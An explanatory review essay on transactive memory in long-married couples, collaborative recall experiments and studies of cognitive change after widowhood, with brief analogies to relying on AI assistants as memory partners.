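# Shared memory between people and AI assistants, and what is lost when the assistant goes

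## What does it mean to share a memory with someone else?

People who live together for a long time usually divide up what they need to remember. One partner keeps track of the bills and the other of the birthdays, and each knows to ask the other. Psychologists call two or more people who share memory in this way a transactive memory system. The social psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues proposed the idea in 1985 to explain how intimate couples think. Barnier, Klein and Harris (2018), in *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*, trace its spread into organisational and educational research. More recently, people have begun to share the work of remembering with AI assistants, meaning general-purpose conversational AI systems that they use repeatedly for everyday or professional tasks. An assistant may store facts about its user's life and do jobs the user once did alone. Sharing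 memory with a spouse or an assistant saves effort while the arrangement lasts, but it is harder to say what a person can still do when it ends.

For *Ageing Together*, Harris, Sutton and colleagues (2022) interviewed 48 older Australian couples, most of them married for decades, about how they remember things from day to day. Some couples shared a diary, in which the wife entered social events and birthdays and the husband noted when an electricity bill was due. Couples like these illustrate nearly every concept in research on shared memory.

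### One memory across two people

Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel set out the theory in a book chapter, *Cognitive Interdependence in Close Relationships* (1985). Psychologists divide individual memory into three stages: taking in information (encoding), keeping it (storage) and getting it back when needed (retrieval). Wegner and his colleagues proposed that in a close couple, each of these stages can span both people.

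Suppose a couple's electricity bill arrives while the husband is out. His wife opens it, sees what it is and leaves it on his desk. They divide the encoding between them, because she leaves it to him to learn the amount and the date. He then stores the details, while she stores only the fact that he knows them. When the electricity company phones a month later and she picks up, she retrieves the answer by calling him to the phone.

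Partners often retrieve a memory together, each supplying a piece that prompts the other to remember more. An essay in the magazine New Philosopher describes a husband who cannot tell past dinner parties apart until his wife, who remembers the guests and even their clothes, gives him a few hints. Then some of it comes back. He thinks he could not retrieve his own memories of those evenings without her.

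The wife knows that her husband has the details of the bill. This is an entry in her directory, which is her knowledge of who, or what, holds which information. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) explain the directory by comparing people to separate computers that share their contents. No machine can read another's memory directly, so each keeps a short record of what the others contain. People are in the same position, and the record works only as long as it is roughly up to date.

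The same paper describes how people build this directory. With a stranger, they rely on stereotypes about age and sex. Partners can do better by agreeing on who does what, and the one who agrees to do the bills becomes the couple's store of financial information. They may also notice over time who is better at something, sometimes only because the other is so bad at it. Partners also keep track of who has had access to information. For example, whoever took the call about Saturday's party presumably knows when it starts.

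Some direct evidence suggests that couples have such directories and that partners' versions match. Wegner and his co-authors separately asked the members of dating couples which partner knew more about each of seven topics, including food, history and television. Partners agreed on an average of 5.52 topics. Pairs of strangers, who had to compare themselves with a typical person of the opposite sex, agreed on 4.04, and guessing would have produced 3.5. Only about a fifth of the couples lived together, so a directory of sorts seems to form early. The experiment also tested what the couples could recall, and those results complicate this account.

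A directory can also mislead. If one partner has always remembered the way on car journeys and the other suddenly starts doing it too, they will duplicate effort on some trips, while on others each will rely on the other and neither will know the way.

Lewis and Herndon (2011) argue in *Transactive Memory Systems*, a critical review of the research on teams, that the popular definition of transactive memory, "a shared understanding of who knows what", leaves out too much. A husband and wife who both know everything about the bills, and know that they both know it, fit this definition but have no division of labour. The definition also leaves out how the system changes. In the 1985 theory, the system includes both an organised store of knowledge and the processes of encoding, storage and retrieval that keep altering it. Each time the wife asks her husband about money and gets a good answer,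 she becomes surer that he is the person to ask, so more financial information goes to him and he learns more about it. Two people can also sometimes combine what they know to work out something neither knew before. If she remembers that his sister's birthday is in the first week of March, and he remembers that the insurance payment goes out that same week, they can work out that they should buy the present in February.

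Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel argued that when a partner leaves or dies, the survivor loses both the facts the partner knew and the exchanges that helped the survivor reach their own memories. The survivor may lose access to whole stretches of their past, and may not notice, because the person who would have brought them up is gone. This was a deduction from the theory, not a finding. Studies of bereavement could test it.

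### Specialization, credibility and coordination

Researchers can't observe a directory directly, so they look for outward signs that one is in use. They have settled on three, which came from observing laboratory groups assemble electronic equipment.

*Specialization* means that each member knows things the others do not, as when he keeps track of the bills and she keeps track of the birthdays. *Credibility* means that members trust what the others know and rely on it, so she does not check the due date he gives her. *Coordination* means that they can draw on and combine each other's knowledge without much confusion, so that they can pay the bill and buy the birthday present out of the same month's money. *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field* (Lewis, 2003) turned these signs into a 15-item questionnaire for work teams, and *Transactive memory systems scale for couples* (Hewitt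 and Roberts, 2015) reworded it for people in romantic relationships.

Hewitt and Roberts call specialization, credibility and coordination the "components" of a couple's system, a reading Lewis and Herndon warn against. The three are signs of a transactive memory system rather than parts of it, as a fever is a sign of an infection, so they count as evidence only when they appear together. A team may coordinate well because it has a strict timetable or a boss who assigns every job. A couple may be highly specialized because they take no interest in each other's affairs, which is closer to having no shared memory than to having one.

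Researchers developed the three signs for teams, but there is some evidence that they also suit marriages. In *I remember where the galaxies are and you remember where the stocks* (2023), 39 older long-married couples described how they share the work of remembering, and their descriptions fitted all three signs. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because the study's researchers were looking for those themes in the interviews.

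### A partner and a notebook

Sharing memory with a spouse is one of many forms of cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define this as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less of the mind, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone. Unlike tilting the head, setting a reminder changes the state of an object, as Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) point out in *Get the unbalance right*. Offloading memory mostly involves objects, such as a note, a phone or an assistant.

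One could think of a partner as simply a very good notebook, and the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) come close to this view in *The Extended Mind*. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Their case rests on four features: Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at its contents easily, he trusts them automatically, and they are there because he consciously accepted them earlier. They see no reason in principle why one partner's beliefs could not play the same role for the other in an "unusually interdependent couple".

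Three of the features carry over to the couple with the bills well enough. The last does not. The wife never accepted the details of the electricity tariff at any earlier time, because she never knew them. Her husband holds things for her that did not pass through her mind at all. (Clark and Chalmers themselves call this fourth condition arguable, so they need not be troubled by the example.)

People also differ from devices in what they do to maintain a shared memory. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* applies the term transactive memory to a person and a device, because information is then stored partly in the head and partly outside it. Heersmink and Sutton, in *Cognition and the Web*, think that most use of the web lacks what makes the human case special. They draw on Wegner's later work for three processes that a human system has to keep going: members update their directories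 as they learn what the others know, pass new information to whoever is best placed to keep it, and work out whom to ask and in what order. These processes depend on people who, in Wegner's phrase, "accept responsibility for knowledge". The wife who hears at a party that a niece has had a baby will remember the date without anyone telling her to, whereas a notebook contains only what somebody wrote in it. But a partner, unlike a notebook, also has purposes of their own, and can refuse to tell or want something different.

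Interviews by Harris and her colleagues show that spouses often help each other remember without being asked. On a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, members of 58 older couples, married for some fifty years, gave diaries, lists and similar aids an average of 3.99 and reliance on another person only 2.51, the lowest score of any strategy. The questionnaire asked about deliberately seeking help, so the scores left out much of the help these couples gave each other. One man explained his low scores by saying that his wife knew all the children's telephone numbers, so he did not have to.

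The same interviews show that relying on a partner and relying on a notebook partly overlap. The couples described 113 memory aids, mostly paper calendars and diaries, and for 43 of them there was some sign that one spouse used the aid through the other. Husbands benefited in this way far more often than wives. One said he used no memory aids, then recalled that his wife always carried a diary and that the two of them were always together. The diary would outlast her, but it might not be much use to him if he had never opened it.

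### Two kinds of loss

When a partner goes, the survivor loses access to what only the partner knew. If a husband dies and only he knew which account was used for the electricity bill, his wife has nobody to ask. Her own memory may be as good as it was the week before, but she can't recall the answer because she never knew it.

Her own abilities are a separate matter, and may have changed during the years of reliance or may change after the loss. Perhaps she paid all her own bills before she married and has become slow and unsure at it after thirty years of leaving it to him. Or perhaps she manages the bills but begins to forget birthdays in the months after the funeral, though remembering them was always her job.

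Wegner and his co-authors came close to this distinction in 1991, when they separated the "sheer loss" of what a partner knew from the further difficulties that follow. They expected a newly single person to handle information in the partner's old areas badly for a while, and to miss things in their own areas in the confusion. They thought a new partner might not help much at first, since the new division of labour could clash with old habits. They suggested this in the closing paragraph of a paper on an experiment with student couples who were still together, so it is a conjecture, though a sensible one.

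The two kinds of loss call for different remedies. A written list of accounts and due dates would replace most of what the husband knew, but it would not restore a faded skill, which takes practice, or relieve the effects of grief. An observer can also easily confuse the two losses. A widow who cannot sort out the electricity bill may have lost the ability or may never have had it. Telling which requires knowing how well she used to manage, or how well comparable people manage if they never handed the job over. Relying on someone else does not have to leave a person worse off. Lewis and Herndon note that people who can leave one field to somebody else are free to go deeper into their own.

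### General ability and the personal store

What an AI assistant provides needs to be divided further, into general ability and a personal store. General ability is what the assistant can do for anyone, such as explaining a clause in a tenancy agreement. Another assistant of similar quality could immediately do the same. The personal store is what one assistant holds about one user: saved facts, past conversations, files and preferences. If a tenant has discussed a leaking roof with the same assistant for two years, those conversations record what the landlord promised and when. A different assistant, however capable, starts without that record.

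The tenant's own skill at writing to a landlord belongs to neither. *Outsourcing cognition*, an article on the psychological costs of convenience, argues that people who chronically rely on AI lose some of their capacity for long-term recall. If that is right, a better assistant would hide this loss, and a complete copy of the old conversations would not restore the capacity.

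## Do people remember more together than alone?

The 1985 theory implies that two people who know each other well should remember more as a pair than they could separately. But in the 1990s, psychologists testing groups in the laboratory mostly found that people who recalled a list together came up with fewer items than the same number of people working separately. Long-married couples sometimes do better than these groups, and did far better on one task, but their results depend on what they are remembering and how they go about it.

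### Counting what a group remembers

Three people will nearly always recall more than one person, even if the three never meet, so the useful comparison is between three people who work together and three who work alone. Guynn (2024), in *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups*, describes the experiment that gave collaborative inhibition its name. The psychologists Weldon and Bellinger had participants study a word list or a folk tale, then recall it either alone or in groups of three. They combined the answers of three people who had worked alone, counting repeated answers once, and compared this pooled score with a real group's score. Psychologists call the three solo workers a nominal group because they are a group in name only.

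Suppose a couple study a shopping list of a dozen items. Tested alone, the wife recalls milk, eggs, bread, rice and soap, and the husband recalls bread, rice, tea and lemons. Their pooled score is seven, because bread and rice count only once. If they had worked together and recalled six items, they would have fallen one short of their pooled score, which is called collaborative inhibition. They might well think that talking had helped, because six is more than either recalled alone. If they had instead recalled eight, because his mention of tea reminded her of sugar, which neither had recalled alone, they would have shown collaborative facilitation.

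*Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combined 185 comparisons from 77 articles, with 19,492 participants, and found that the shortfall was robust. *Examining the time course of post collaborative benefits across word lists* (Wei, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier meta-analysis that put its size at 0.56 standard deviations. Psychologists would usually call that a medium-sized effect. Researchers find it more reliably in groups of three or four than in pairs, so a couple may have less to lose than most of the groups studied.

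### Losing one's place

The most widely cited explanation is retrieval strategy disruption, in which hearing other people disrupts one's own order of recall (Marion and Thorley, 2016, *A meta-analytic review of collaborative inhibition and postcollaborative memory*). The wife in the example might go through the supermarket aisle by aisle, while her husband thinks of the week's meals. Each method works well enough alone. But if he calls out "lemons" for Friday's fish while she is still listing dairy products, the interruption may make her forget the eggs.

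If this is right, the shortfall should shrink when people have no recall order of their own to disrupt. Guynn reviews several experiments in which it did. In one, participants learned pairs of words. Groups showed inhibition when they recalled the pairs freely, but not when they were given the first word of each pair and had to supply the second, which left them little use for an order of their own. The shortfall also shrank when everyone in the group had studied the list in the same order. It disappeared when there was a delay between learning and recall, of two hours in one experiment and a week in another, presumably because each person's own order had faded by then.

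Laziness is a less likely cause. People may try less hard when others share the work, but Luo and colleagues cite two studies in which the shortfall remained even after researchers raised participants' motivation. Barber, Harris and Rajaram, in *Why two heads apart are better than two heads together*, argue that disrupted order cannot explain the whole shortfall either. Another possibility is that hearing some items makes the unmentioned ones harder to recall, an effect called retrieval inhibition. People should be able to recall the missing items later, when alone, if the group only disrupted the order in which they remember things, but not if inhibition weakened their memory of those items.

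### A division of labour imposed from outside

The 1991 experiment in which dating couples judged who knew more about food, history and five other topics also tested their memory. Wegner and colleagues kept some of the 59 couples together and split up the others, pairing each person with someone of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair then studied cards with 64 sentences on the seven topics, such as "Midori is a Japanese melon liqueur". They had to remember the underlined word or phrase in each sentence and could not talk.

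For some pairs, the experimenter also assigned each person topics to be the expert on. One might get food and history and the other everything else, with cards on the table showing who had which topics. The researchers took each division from another participant's answers about who knew more, so it matched a couple's own habits only by chance. After five minutes on a jigsaw puzzle, the two separated and each wrote down everything they could remember.

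A pair scored a point for every item that at least one of them had written down, which was in effect a pooled score. Unlike in the standard experiment, nobody recalled anything aloud, so nobody could disrupt their partner's order of recall. Because everyone had studied the cards expecting a joint test, the scores show how well each pair divided the learning.

Without assigned topics, couples remembered an average of 31.40 items and pairs of strangers remembered 27.64. When topics were assigned, the couples' average fell to 23.75, while the strangers' rose to 30.14. The paper also gives the strangers' averages as 25.43 and 30.78, but their gain is too small to rule out chance on either set of figures. The evidence that couples did better than strangers without assigned topics is weak, because the difference is statistically significant only under the more lenient test that the researchers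 used after predicting its direction. It is much clearer that assigning topics harmed the couples' recall.

When the researchers sorted the items by who normally knew the topic and who had been assigned it, people working with their own partners did significantly worse than people working with strangers on only one kind of item: those on a topic that they already regarded as theirs and that the experimenter had also assigned to them. They recalled 17% of these, against 28% for people working with strangers. For example, someone who knew more than her boyfriend about psychology tended to forget the psychology items if the experimenter had told her to remember them. The researchers had instead expected the scheme to clash with habit, so that a woman who always left history to her boyfriend would only sometimes follow an instruction to remember it herself.

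Wegner and colleagues compare this to a tennis stroke that falters when the player analyses it. They also suggest that spelling out a job people normally do without discussion may make them unsure or overconfident about it. They ruled out a general upset because couples with assigned topics did just as well on the jigsaw. The finding about people's own topics comes from only 21 pairs, and nobody had predicted it. We can be fairly confident that the scheme hurt couples, but not about why.

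Couples may still benefit from explicit arrangements. The scheme in the experiment was arbitrary and new, and the couples had no chance to practise it. Outside experiments, couples often make their own rules. One couple interviewed by Harris and colleagues for *Ageing Together* had worked out a system for their shared diary, in which the husband wrote his engagements in red on one side and the wife wrote hers in pencil on the other. Another wife said that the way she and her husband remembered together had "sort of grown over the decades" and that they were no longer aware of what they did.

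### Couples with decades of practice

The dating couples had been close for less than two years on average, and they could not talk during the test. Studies of older couples have tested people with far more practice and let them help each other aloud.

In one of the first studies, in 2011, Celia Harris and her colleagues asked 12 long-married couples to recall names from their social club. Some couples recalled more together than in their pooled solo answers and others recalled less, according to a summary in *Collaborative Facilitation in Older Couples* (Barnier, Harris and colleagues, 2018).

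*Going episodic* (Harris, Barnier and colleagues, 2017) suggests that counting recalled items misses part of what couples remember together. Older couples recalled a word list and then the trips they had taken together. Judged by the number of items, they did worse together on both tasks. But they recalled more specific details about the trips together than they did apart, and the couples who went into more detail tended to name fewer trips. A couple who stop to work out which hotel had the broken lift, for example, will get through fewer trips than a couple who simply list them. This lowers their score on the task, but people reminiscing at home are rarely trying to produce a list.

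Barnier, Priddis and colleagues, in *Reaping what they sow*, likewise found that 20 long-married couples gave more relevant details of past events together than alone. Older people tend to recall fewer such details than younger people, so remembering together could help them.

The 2018 study by Barnier and colleagues is the most thorough. The researchers visited 39 couples at home. The spouses were healthy, aged 68 to 90, and had been married for an average of 49 years. In the first session, husband and wife worked in separate rooms. Each heard a list of 24 words three times, tried to recall it after each reading, and tried again 20 minutes later. During the wait, each had two minutes to name as many European countries as possible and two minutes to name mutual friends by full name, excluding family. A week later, the couple repeated the tasks together, with a new word list and four minutes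 each for the countries and the friends. The researchers compared each couple's joint score with its pooled solo score.

| Task | Pooled solo recall | Joint recall | Difference | Difference two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, first attempt | 13.81 | 11.92 | −1.89 | −1.53 |
| Word list, fourth attempt | 20.51 | 20.43 | −0.08 | −1.17 |
| European countries | 26.56 | 29.79 | +3.23 | +2.91 |
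| Mutual friends | 30.85 | 47.64 | +16.79 | +12.84 |

The last column covers the 32 couples who took part again about two years later and compares their joint recall then with their original solo scores.

On the first attempt at the word list, the couples showed ordinary collaborative inhibition. By the fourth attempt, the inhibition had gone, but marriage may not be the reason, since Guynn reports that repeated study and testing also removes it in ordinary laboratory groups. But when the couples listed friends together, they named over 50% more than their separate lists contained. Many of the extra names must already have been in at least one partner's memory, though neither had recalled them alone.

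A weakness of the design is that every couple worked alone first and together second. By the joint session they had already practised naming countries and friends, the two tasks that gained from collaboration, whereas the word list was new. Barnier and colleagues reply that the pattern held two years later, with no solo session just beforehand. That makes rehearsal an unlikely explanation for a gain of 13 or 17 names. A comparison group of couples who named their friends alone twice would have shown whether rehearsal was responsible.

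The time limits are less of a worry, because the gain remained among couples in which both partners had stopped naming friends before their two minutes alone ran out. About 28% of people were still producing names at that point, so the limit may have cut some solo lists short.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from being married and how much from what the couples were asked to recall. The study included no pairs of strangers, who could have named countries but would have had no mutual friends to name. Perhaps two people who had shared an office for years would do just as well with the names of former colleagues.

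Reviewers disagree about couples in general. Guynn cites studies in which married couples showed as much inhibition as other groups, and concludes that knowing each other makes no consistent difference. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which neither older nor younger couples showed any inhibition, and their own meta-analysis found that the relationship between group members did matter. Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between tasks, since the 39 couples showed inhibition, no effect and facilitation within a single session of about an hour and a half.

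### Ways of talking

Couples also differed widely in how much working together helped them, and these differences lasted. Those who gained most on the countries and the friends tended to gain most again two years later, with correlations of about 0.5. Barnier and colleagues found that couples' scores on an intimacy questionnaire, their ages and the length of their marriages did not predict how much they gained.

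How they went about the task was a better guide. Some couples agreed on a plan, such as starting with their church friends, or with those who lived furthest north and then working down the coast. Couples who used more of these plans gained more from working together on the friends task and on the first attempt at the word list, though not on the countries. This fits the idea of disrupted order well. A couple who agree to start with the church friends are both thinking about the same group, so a name from one is more likely to prompt the other than to interrupt. When one partner had recalled many more friends than the other in the solo session, the couple tended to use more plans in the joint one, which might mean that the stronger partner was helping the weaker. These are modest correlations selected from many, and the researchers advise caution.

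*Features of successful and unsuccessful collaborative memory conversations in long-married couples* (Harris, Barnier and colleagues, 2019) examined recordings of 39 older couples naming countries and friends together. The couples who did well gave each other cues, responded to them, repeated what the other had said, made encouraging comments about how they were doing, and kept going.

The evidence is less clear on what harms recall. In the 2011 study of 12 couples, those who did well avoided correcting each other and disagreeing. In the larger 2019 study, corrections and arguments about how to proceed were associated with one partner doing most of the talking, but not with lower recall. A couple can score well when the husband lists the countries of Europe while his wife listens, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that they remembered together.

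People other than spouses can also learn to remember more together than apart. Barnier and colleagues mention a study in which experienced pilots, whose training includes how to communicate, did so when the material was about flying. They also describe a study in which very old couples showed inhibition on average, but those who divided up responsibilities and agreed about who did what did not. So the division of labour at the centre of the 1985 theory may well help couples who already have one.

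Most of what couples need to remember at home is more like a dentist's appointment than a list of countries. *Ageing Together*, by Harris and colleagues, used a questionnaire and found a strong correlation (0.71) between husbands' and wives' use of diaries, notes and similar aids. Their use of mental tricks, such as running through the alphabet to find a name, was only weakly correlated, if at all. This suggests that couples build a shared system of external aids while each partner keeps their own mental tricks, although organised people may also tend to marry each other. The researchers asked people what they did but did not test how well it worked, so the study cannot show that a shared calendar improves memory.

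### What stays with each person afterwards

Joint recall also changes what each person can remember later on their own. The effects are mixed.

The main benefit is re-exposure. When the wife with the shopping list says "milk", her husband gets a second chance to learn it. Wei and colleagues tested how long this benefit lasts. In their experiment, 252 students learned word lists and short passages alone, then recalled them either alone or with another student. Everyone took a final test alone, after five minutes, two days or a week. The pairs showed the usual inhibition at first. But on the final test, they remembered more correct material than students who had worked alone, even after a week. Some other experiments have found only a slight benefit, or none.

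Remembering together may make it harder to recall later what nobody mentioned. Wei and colleagues cite research in which the shortfall from working together persisted on later tests, as would be expected from retrieval inhibition but not from a temporary loss of one's place. If the couple talk through their list and neither says "soap", she may find it harder to recall the next day, although she would have remembered it on her own.

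Errors can also pass from one person to the other. People tend to catch each other's mistakes while they are talking, and in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, pairs recalled fewer false items than individuals whose answers were pooled. But this advantage had disappeared by the final solo test. Other experiments have found that working together can leave people with more errors afterwards, when partners discuss a mistake without correcting it. If one partner says that sugar was on the list and the other lets it pass, the second may later remember seeing it there. A person could pick up an AI assistant's mistake in much the same way.

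These experiments mostly tested students in a single conversation, and nobody knows how the effects build up over fifty years of marriage. A couple who often retell the same stories might each come to remember them very well, mistakes included, and forget the ones they never tell. If so, a test of one partner's memory after the other has gone would partly measure what the couple used to talk about.

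How someone works with a memory partner may matter more than how much the partner knows. A partner who offers a hint and waits can bring back something that neither would have remembered alone. One who recites everything in their own order may make the other person forget what they were about to say. Problem-solving with AI offers a rough parallel. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked interactively with an AI model, and that they gained even on problems the model could not solve alone. In a separate dataset, people who simply received the AI's advice gained nothing when it was wrong.

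The 1991 experiment is a reason to be careful with any new partner, or new software, that brings its own way of dividing up who remembers what. The couples in it failed to learn the new arrangement and also got worse at the part they had always done. They might have recovered with practice, but the experiment ended after one session.

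## What happens to thinking after a spouse dies?

If long-married couples share a memory, as the 1985 theory holds, a widow should lose part of it when her husband dies. In several long surveys, researchers have tested older people's memory and reasoning every few years, and some participants lost a spouse between tests. Many of the studies found that widowed people's scores fell faster than married people's. Others found no lasting change, and a few found that some women's scores rose. All of them tested people individually, which can show whether a survivor's abilities changed but gives little information about what the survivor could no longer get from the spouse.

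### Widowed people and married people

In *Widowhood Status as a Risk Factor for Cognitive Decline among Older Adults*, Shin, Kim and Park (2018) used data from the Health and Retirement Study, a large US survey of people over 50, to model how the cognitive scores of 6,766 people changed between 1996 and 2012. They adjusted for education, health and depression, among other things. Widowhood was associated with a decline of 0.47 to 0.81 points (95% confidence interval), and the decline was larger in people who had been widowed longer.

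*Associations of Widowhood and β-Amyloid With Cognitive Decline* (Biddle, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020), a much smaller study, found a decline in memory in particular. The researchers tested 257 healthy older people in the Harvard Aging Brain Study once a year for four years. Participants recalled a story, learned a set of words with hints, matched symbols to numbers against the clock, and took a short general test. Over three years, the married people's combined score rose by 0.13 standard deviations, while the widowed people's fell by 0.16, a medium-sized difference. Some of this difference may have arisen because everyone heard the same story each year and the married people benefited more from the repetition. When the researchers looked at the four tests separately, only the two memory tests showed a clear effect of widowhood.

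Biddle and colleagues also scanned participants' brains for β-amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Among people with high levels, the widowed declined nearly three times as fast as the married. But only 35 participants were widowed, and only seven of them had high levels. The widowed group was also four years older than the married group on average, and had already lost their spouses when the study began, so their scores while married are unknown.

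People who are going to lose a spouse already differ from other married people. *Spousal bereavement and its effects on later life physical and cognitive capability* (Strand, Håberg and colleagues, 2024) followed 5,739 married people aged 50 to 70 in the Norwegian city of Tromsø. Over the next seven or eight years, 6.2% of them lost a spouse. Smokers and people with less education were more likely to be widowed, probably because couples tend to share habits and circumstances. A man who smokes, for example, may well have a wife who smokes, and smoking raises both her risk of dying and his risk of a stroke.

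At the end of the study, the bereaved did worse on every test. Strand and colleagues then matched them with people who had been similar at the start but had not lost a spouse. The two groups did not differ significantly in recall of a 12-word list, but the bereaved still scored 1.33 points lower on a timed symbol test with a maximum score of 96. For about a third of the participants, the researchers also had results on this test from before the bereavement. In that smaller group, taking the earlier results into account reduced the gap from 1.29 points to 0.04, because the bereaved had already been slower before their spouses died.

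*Does widowhood affect cognitive function among Chinese older adults?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) draws on two rounds of a national survey, in 2011 and 2013, with 7,924 people aged 55 and over. Participants tried to recall ten nouns immediately and again four minutes later. In 2011, the 209 people who would lose a spouse before the second round recalled an average of 2.97 words, against 3.43 for people who stayed married. In 2013, after the bereavements, the averages were 2.89 and 3.33, so the gap had not grown. People who were widowed in both rounds did decline slightly faster than the married, by 0.15 of a word over the two years.

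### Before and after the death

A better method is to compare each person with themselves. Suppose a woman recalls nine words on a memory test before her husband's death and eight afterwards, while women of her age who are still married drop by half a word over the same period. The estimated effect of his death is the remaining half a word. This method, called a fixed-effects model, removes the influence of anything about a person that stays constant, such as her schooling, but not of things that change at around the same time as the death, such as an illness of her own.

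Wörn, Comijs and Aartsen (2018), in *Spousal Loss and Change in Cognitive Functioning*, used this method on up to 1,269 people aged 65 and over in the Longitudinal Aging Study Amsterdam. All were married and free of cognitive impairment at the start, and up to 419 lost their spouse over the next twenty years. The researchers tested memory, reasoning, processing speed and general cognitive functioning every three years. They found one robust change, a temporary fall in women's reasoning scores in the second year after the death. Women's memory did not decline, and men showed no robust change on any measure. One result among so many comparisons could easily be chance, so the study is better evidence that most people's test scores hold up than that women's reasoning suffers.

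The largest of these studies, Cabaraban, Bordone and Weber's *Resource or crisis?* (2025), had much the same result for most people. It used a survey of 72,910 people aged 50 and over in 27 European countries and Israel. Participants tried to recall ten words, immediately and after a delay, and named as many animals as they could in a minute. After the researchers adjusted for age, the year of the survey and physical limitations, neither retired women nor retired men had a statistically significant fall in word recall after being widowed. Without those adjustments, the women recalled about half a word less, out of a possible 20 across the two attempts, and the men a little under half a word less, but they were also older by then.

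Two groups did decline. Women who were homemakers when their husbands died recalled fewer words, and men who were still working when their wives died named fewer animals. The men's result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for depressive symptoms at the interview before the death. About 40% of the people classed as homemakers were actually unemployed, sick or disabled.

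Li, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Widowhood and cognitive function among older Chinese*, found larger effects by comparing people with themselves over time. They used the same survey as Zhang and colleagues but added a third round, in 2015. They compared 464 people who were widowed during the study with 4,010 who stayed married, all aged 60 or over. Widowhood lowered word recall by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 42nd percentile. It lowered scores on a test of mental arithmetic, drawing and knowing the date by 0.26 standard deviations. The effects were concentrated among rural people, especially women, and were generally insignificant in cities. A different statistical method gave smaller estimates in the same direction.

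Some of the disagreement therefore reflects real differences between people. A widow in a Chinese village whose children have moved to the city may lose most of her company and income at once, whereas a retired Dutch widow may keep her pension and her friends. But differences in method matter at least as much, since studies using the same American survey have produced conflicting results. Shin and colleagues found a decline. *Life after loss* (Schlameus, Muñoz and Farina, 2026) compared people with themselves over the first two years after a death. Women widowed in midlife scored lower than they had when married, women widowed in older age scored higher, and men's scores did not change. *Marital Dissolution and Cognitive Function in Mid- and Late Adulthood* (Tucker, Farina and Han, 2024) reported the same pattern among 20,114 people, with the dividing line at age 65. But *Within-Person Associations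 Between Marital Dissolution and Subsequent Cognitive Function* (Tucker and Han, 2023) found that widowhood raised women's scores and lowered men's.

The average effect is probably small, since its direction depends on the statistical model. The evidence of harm is stronger for some groups, such as rural Chinese women and perhaps people widowed early. *Marital Loss and Cognitive Function* (2022), another analysis of the American survey, also found lower scores among people widowed at younger ages than among those widowed later.

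### Why scores might fall

Grief seems to explain only part of the cognitive decline that follows a spouse's death. Bereaved people are often depressed and under stress, and both can impair concentration and memory. But *Mental and Physical Health Sequelae of Bereavement in Older Adults* (Domingue, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) found that depression rose immediately after the death and eased within the year, whereas Shin and colleagues found that cognitive decline grew with time. Depression did not explain the decline in the Harvard study, and Zhang and colleagues found that depressive symptoms and physical limitations together accounted for only about 13% of the extra memory decline among long-widowed people. Cognitive decline may also contribute to depression. In a sample of 1,822 widowed Americans, *Depression and Cognitive Decline of Older Adults in the Transition to Widowhood* (Zhao,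 Martin and Lee, 2019) found that poor cognition predicted later depression more strongly than depression predicted later cognition.

A serious effect on a minority might not show up in averages. About 10% of bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder, according to *Emotion regulation in prolonged grief disorder in later life*, the plan for a brain-imaging study. The disorder is an intense yearning for, or preoccupation with, the dead person that lasts at least a year and disrupts daily life. Researchers have linked it to cognitive decline.

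Loneliness is another plausible cause, but these studies mostly measured how much company people had, not how lonely they felt. The widowed people in the Harvard study were more socially active than the married ones. Adjusting for social activity, or for the number of close relationships, made almost no difference to the estimate of their decline. In the Chinese survey, people who took part in social activities had better memory, but this did not explain why widowed people did worse.

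The strain may also begin before the death. A wife who nurses her husband through a long illness may sleep badly and give up most of what she used to do. Hanes and Clouston (2021), in *Does Relationship End Precede Cognitive Decline?*, found support for this explanation in the American survey. It could also explain the higher scores of women widowed in older age, if they were exhausted at the earlier test and had recovered by the later one, although Schlameus and colleagues did not test this. Li and colleagues suggest that caring explains an early dip in scores on their test of arithmetic, drawing and dates. One would expect the strain of caring to get worse as the death approached, but the dip came two survey rounds before the one that recorded the death, and scores were better in the round between.

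The Tromsø results show that shared health risks explain much of the difference between widowed and married people. They are a weaker explanation for a change that starts when a spouse dies, unless both partners' health was failing at the same time.

A spouse is also someone to talk to, argue with and plan around every day. Zhang and colleagues speculate that this may be one of the best sources of mental exercise in later life. But Cabaraban and colleagues found that retired people suffered less than those still working. If Zhang and colleagues were right, one might expect the reverse, since retired people no longer have colleagues to keep them busy. In the Harvard study, people who were divorced or had never married did not decline significantly faster than married people, so living without a spouse does not seem to be enough to cause a decline. However, someone who has been single for decades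 has had more time than a new widow to find other company.

The 1985 theory would suggest the last explanation, the loss of a memory partner. Hanes and Clouston listed this "loss of distributed-cognition partner" as one of five ways the end of a marriage might harm thinking. They reported support for depression, caregiving, and an underlying brain disease that causes both psychiatric symptoms and cognitive decline, but none for the loss of a memory partner.

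Divorce is a poor test of this explanation. A divorced person also loses a memory partner, usually without having nursed them through a final illness, but a couple on bad terms may have stopped relying on each other years earlier, and a divorced person can still phone their former spouse to ask where the insurance papers are. The evidence on divorce is also mixed. *Cognitive Decline After Divorce and Widowhood* (2024) found that decline sped up after widowhood but slowed down after divorce, which would count against the explanation if other studies agreed. But Hanes and Clouston had found faster decline after both, Schlameus and colleagues found no change after divorce, and a Korean study, *Marital transition and cognitive function among older adults*, linked both to a higher risk of decline.

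### What seems to protect people

Shin and colleagues found less decline among widowed people who had more education or at least one living sibling. Siblings could help in several ways, such as by providing company and practical help. They are also among the few people who can help a widow remember her childhood, though nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

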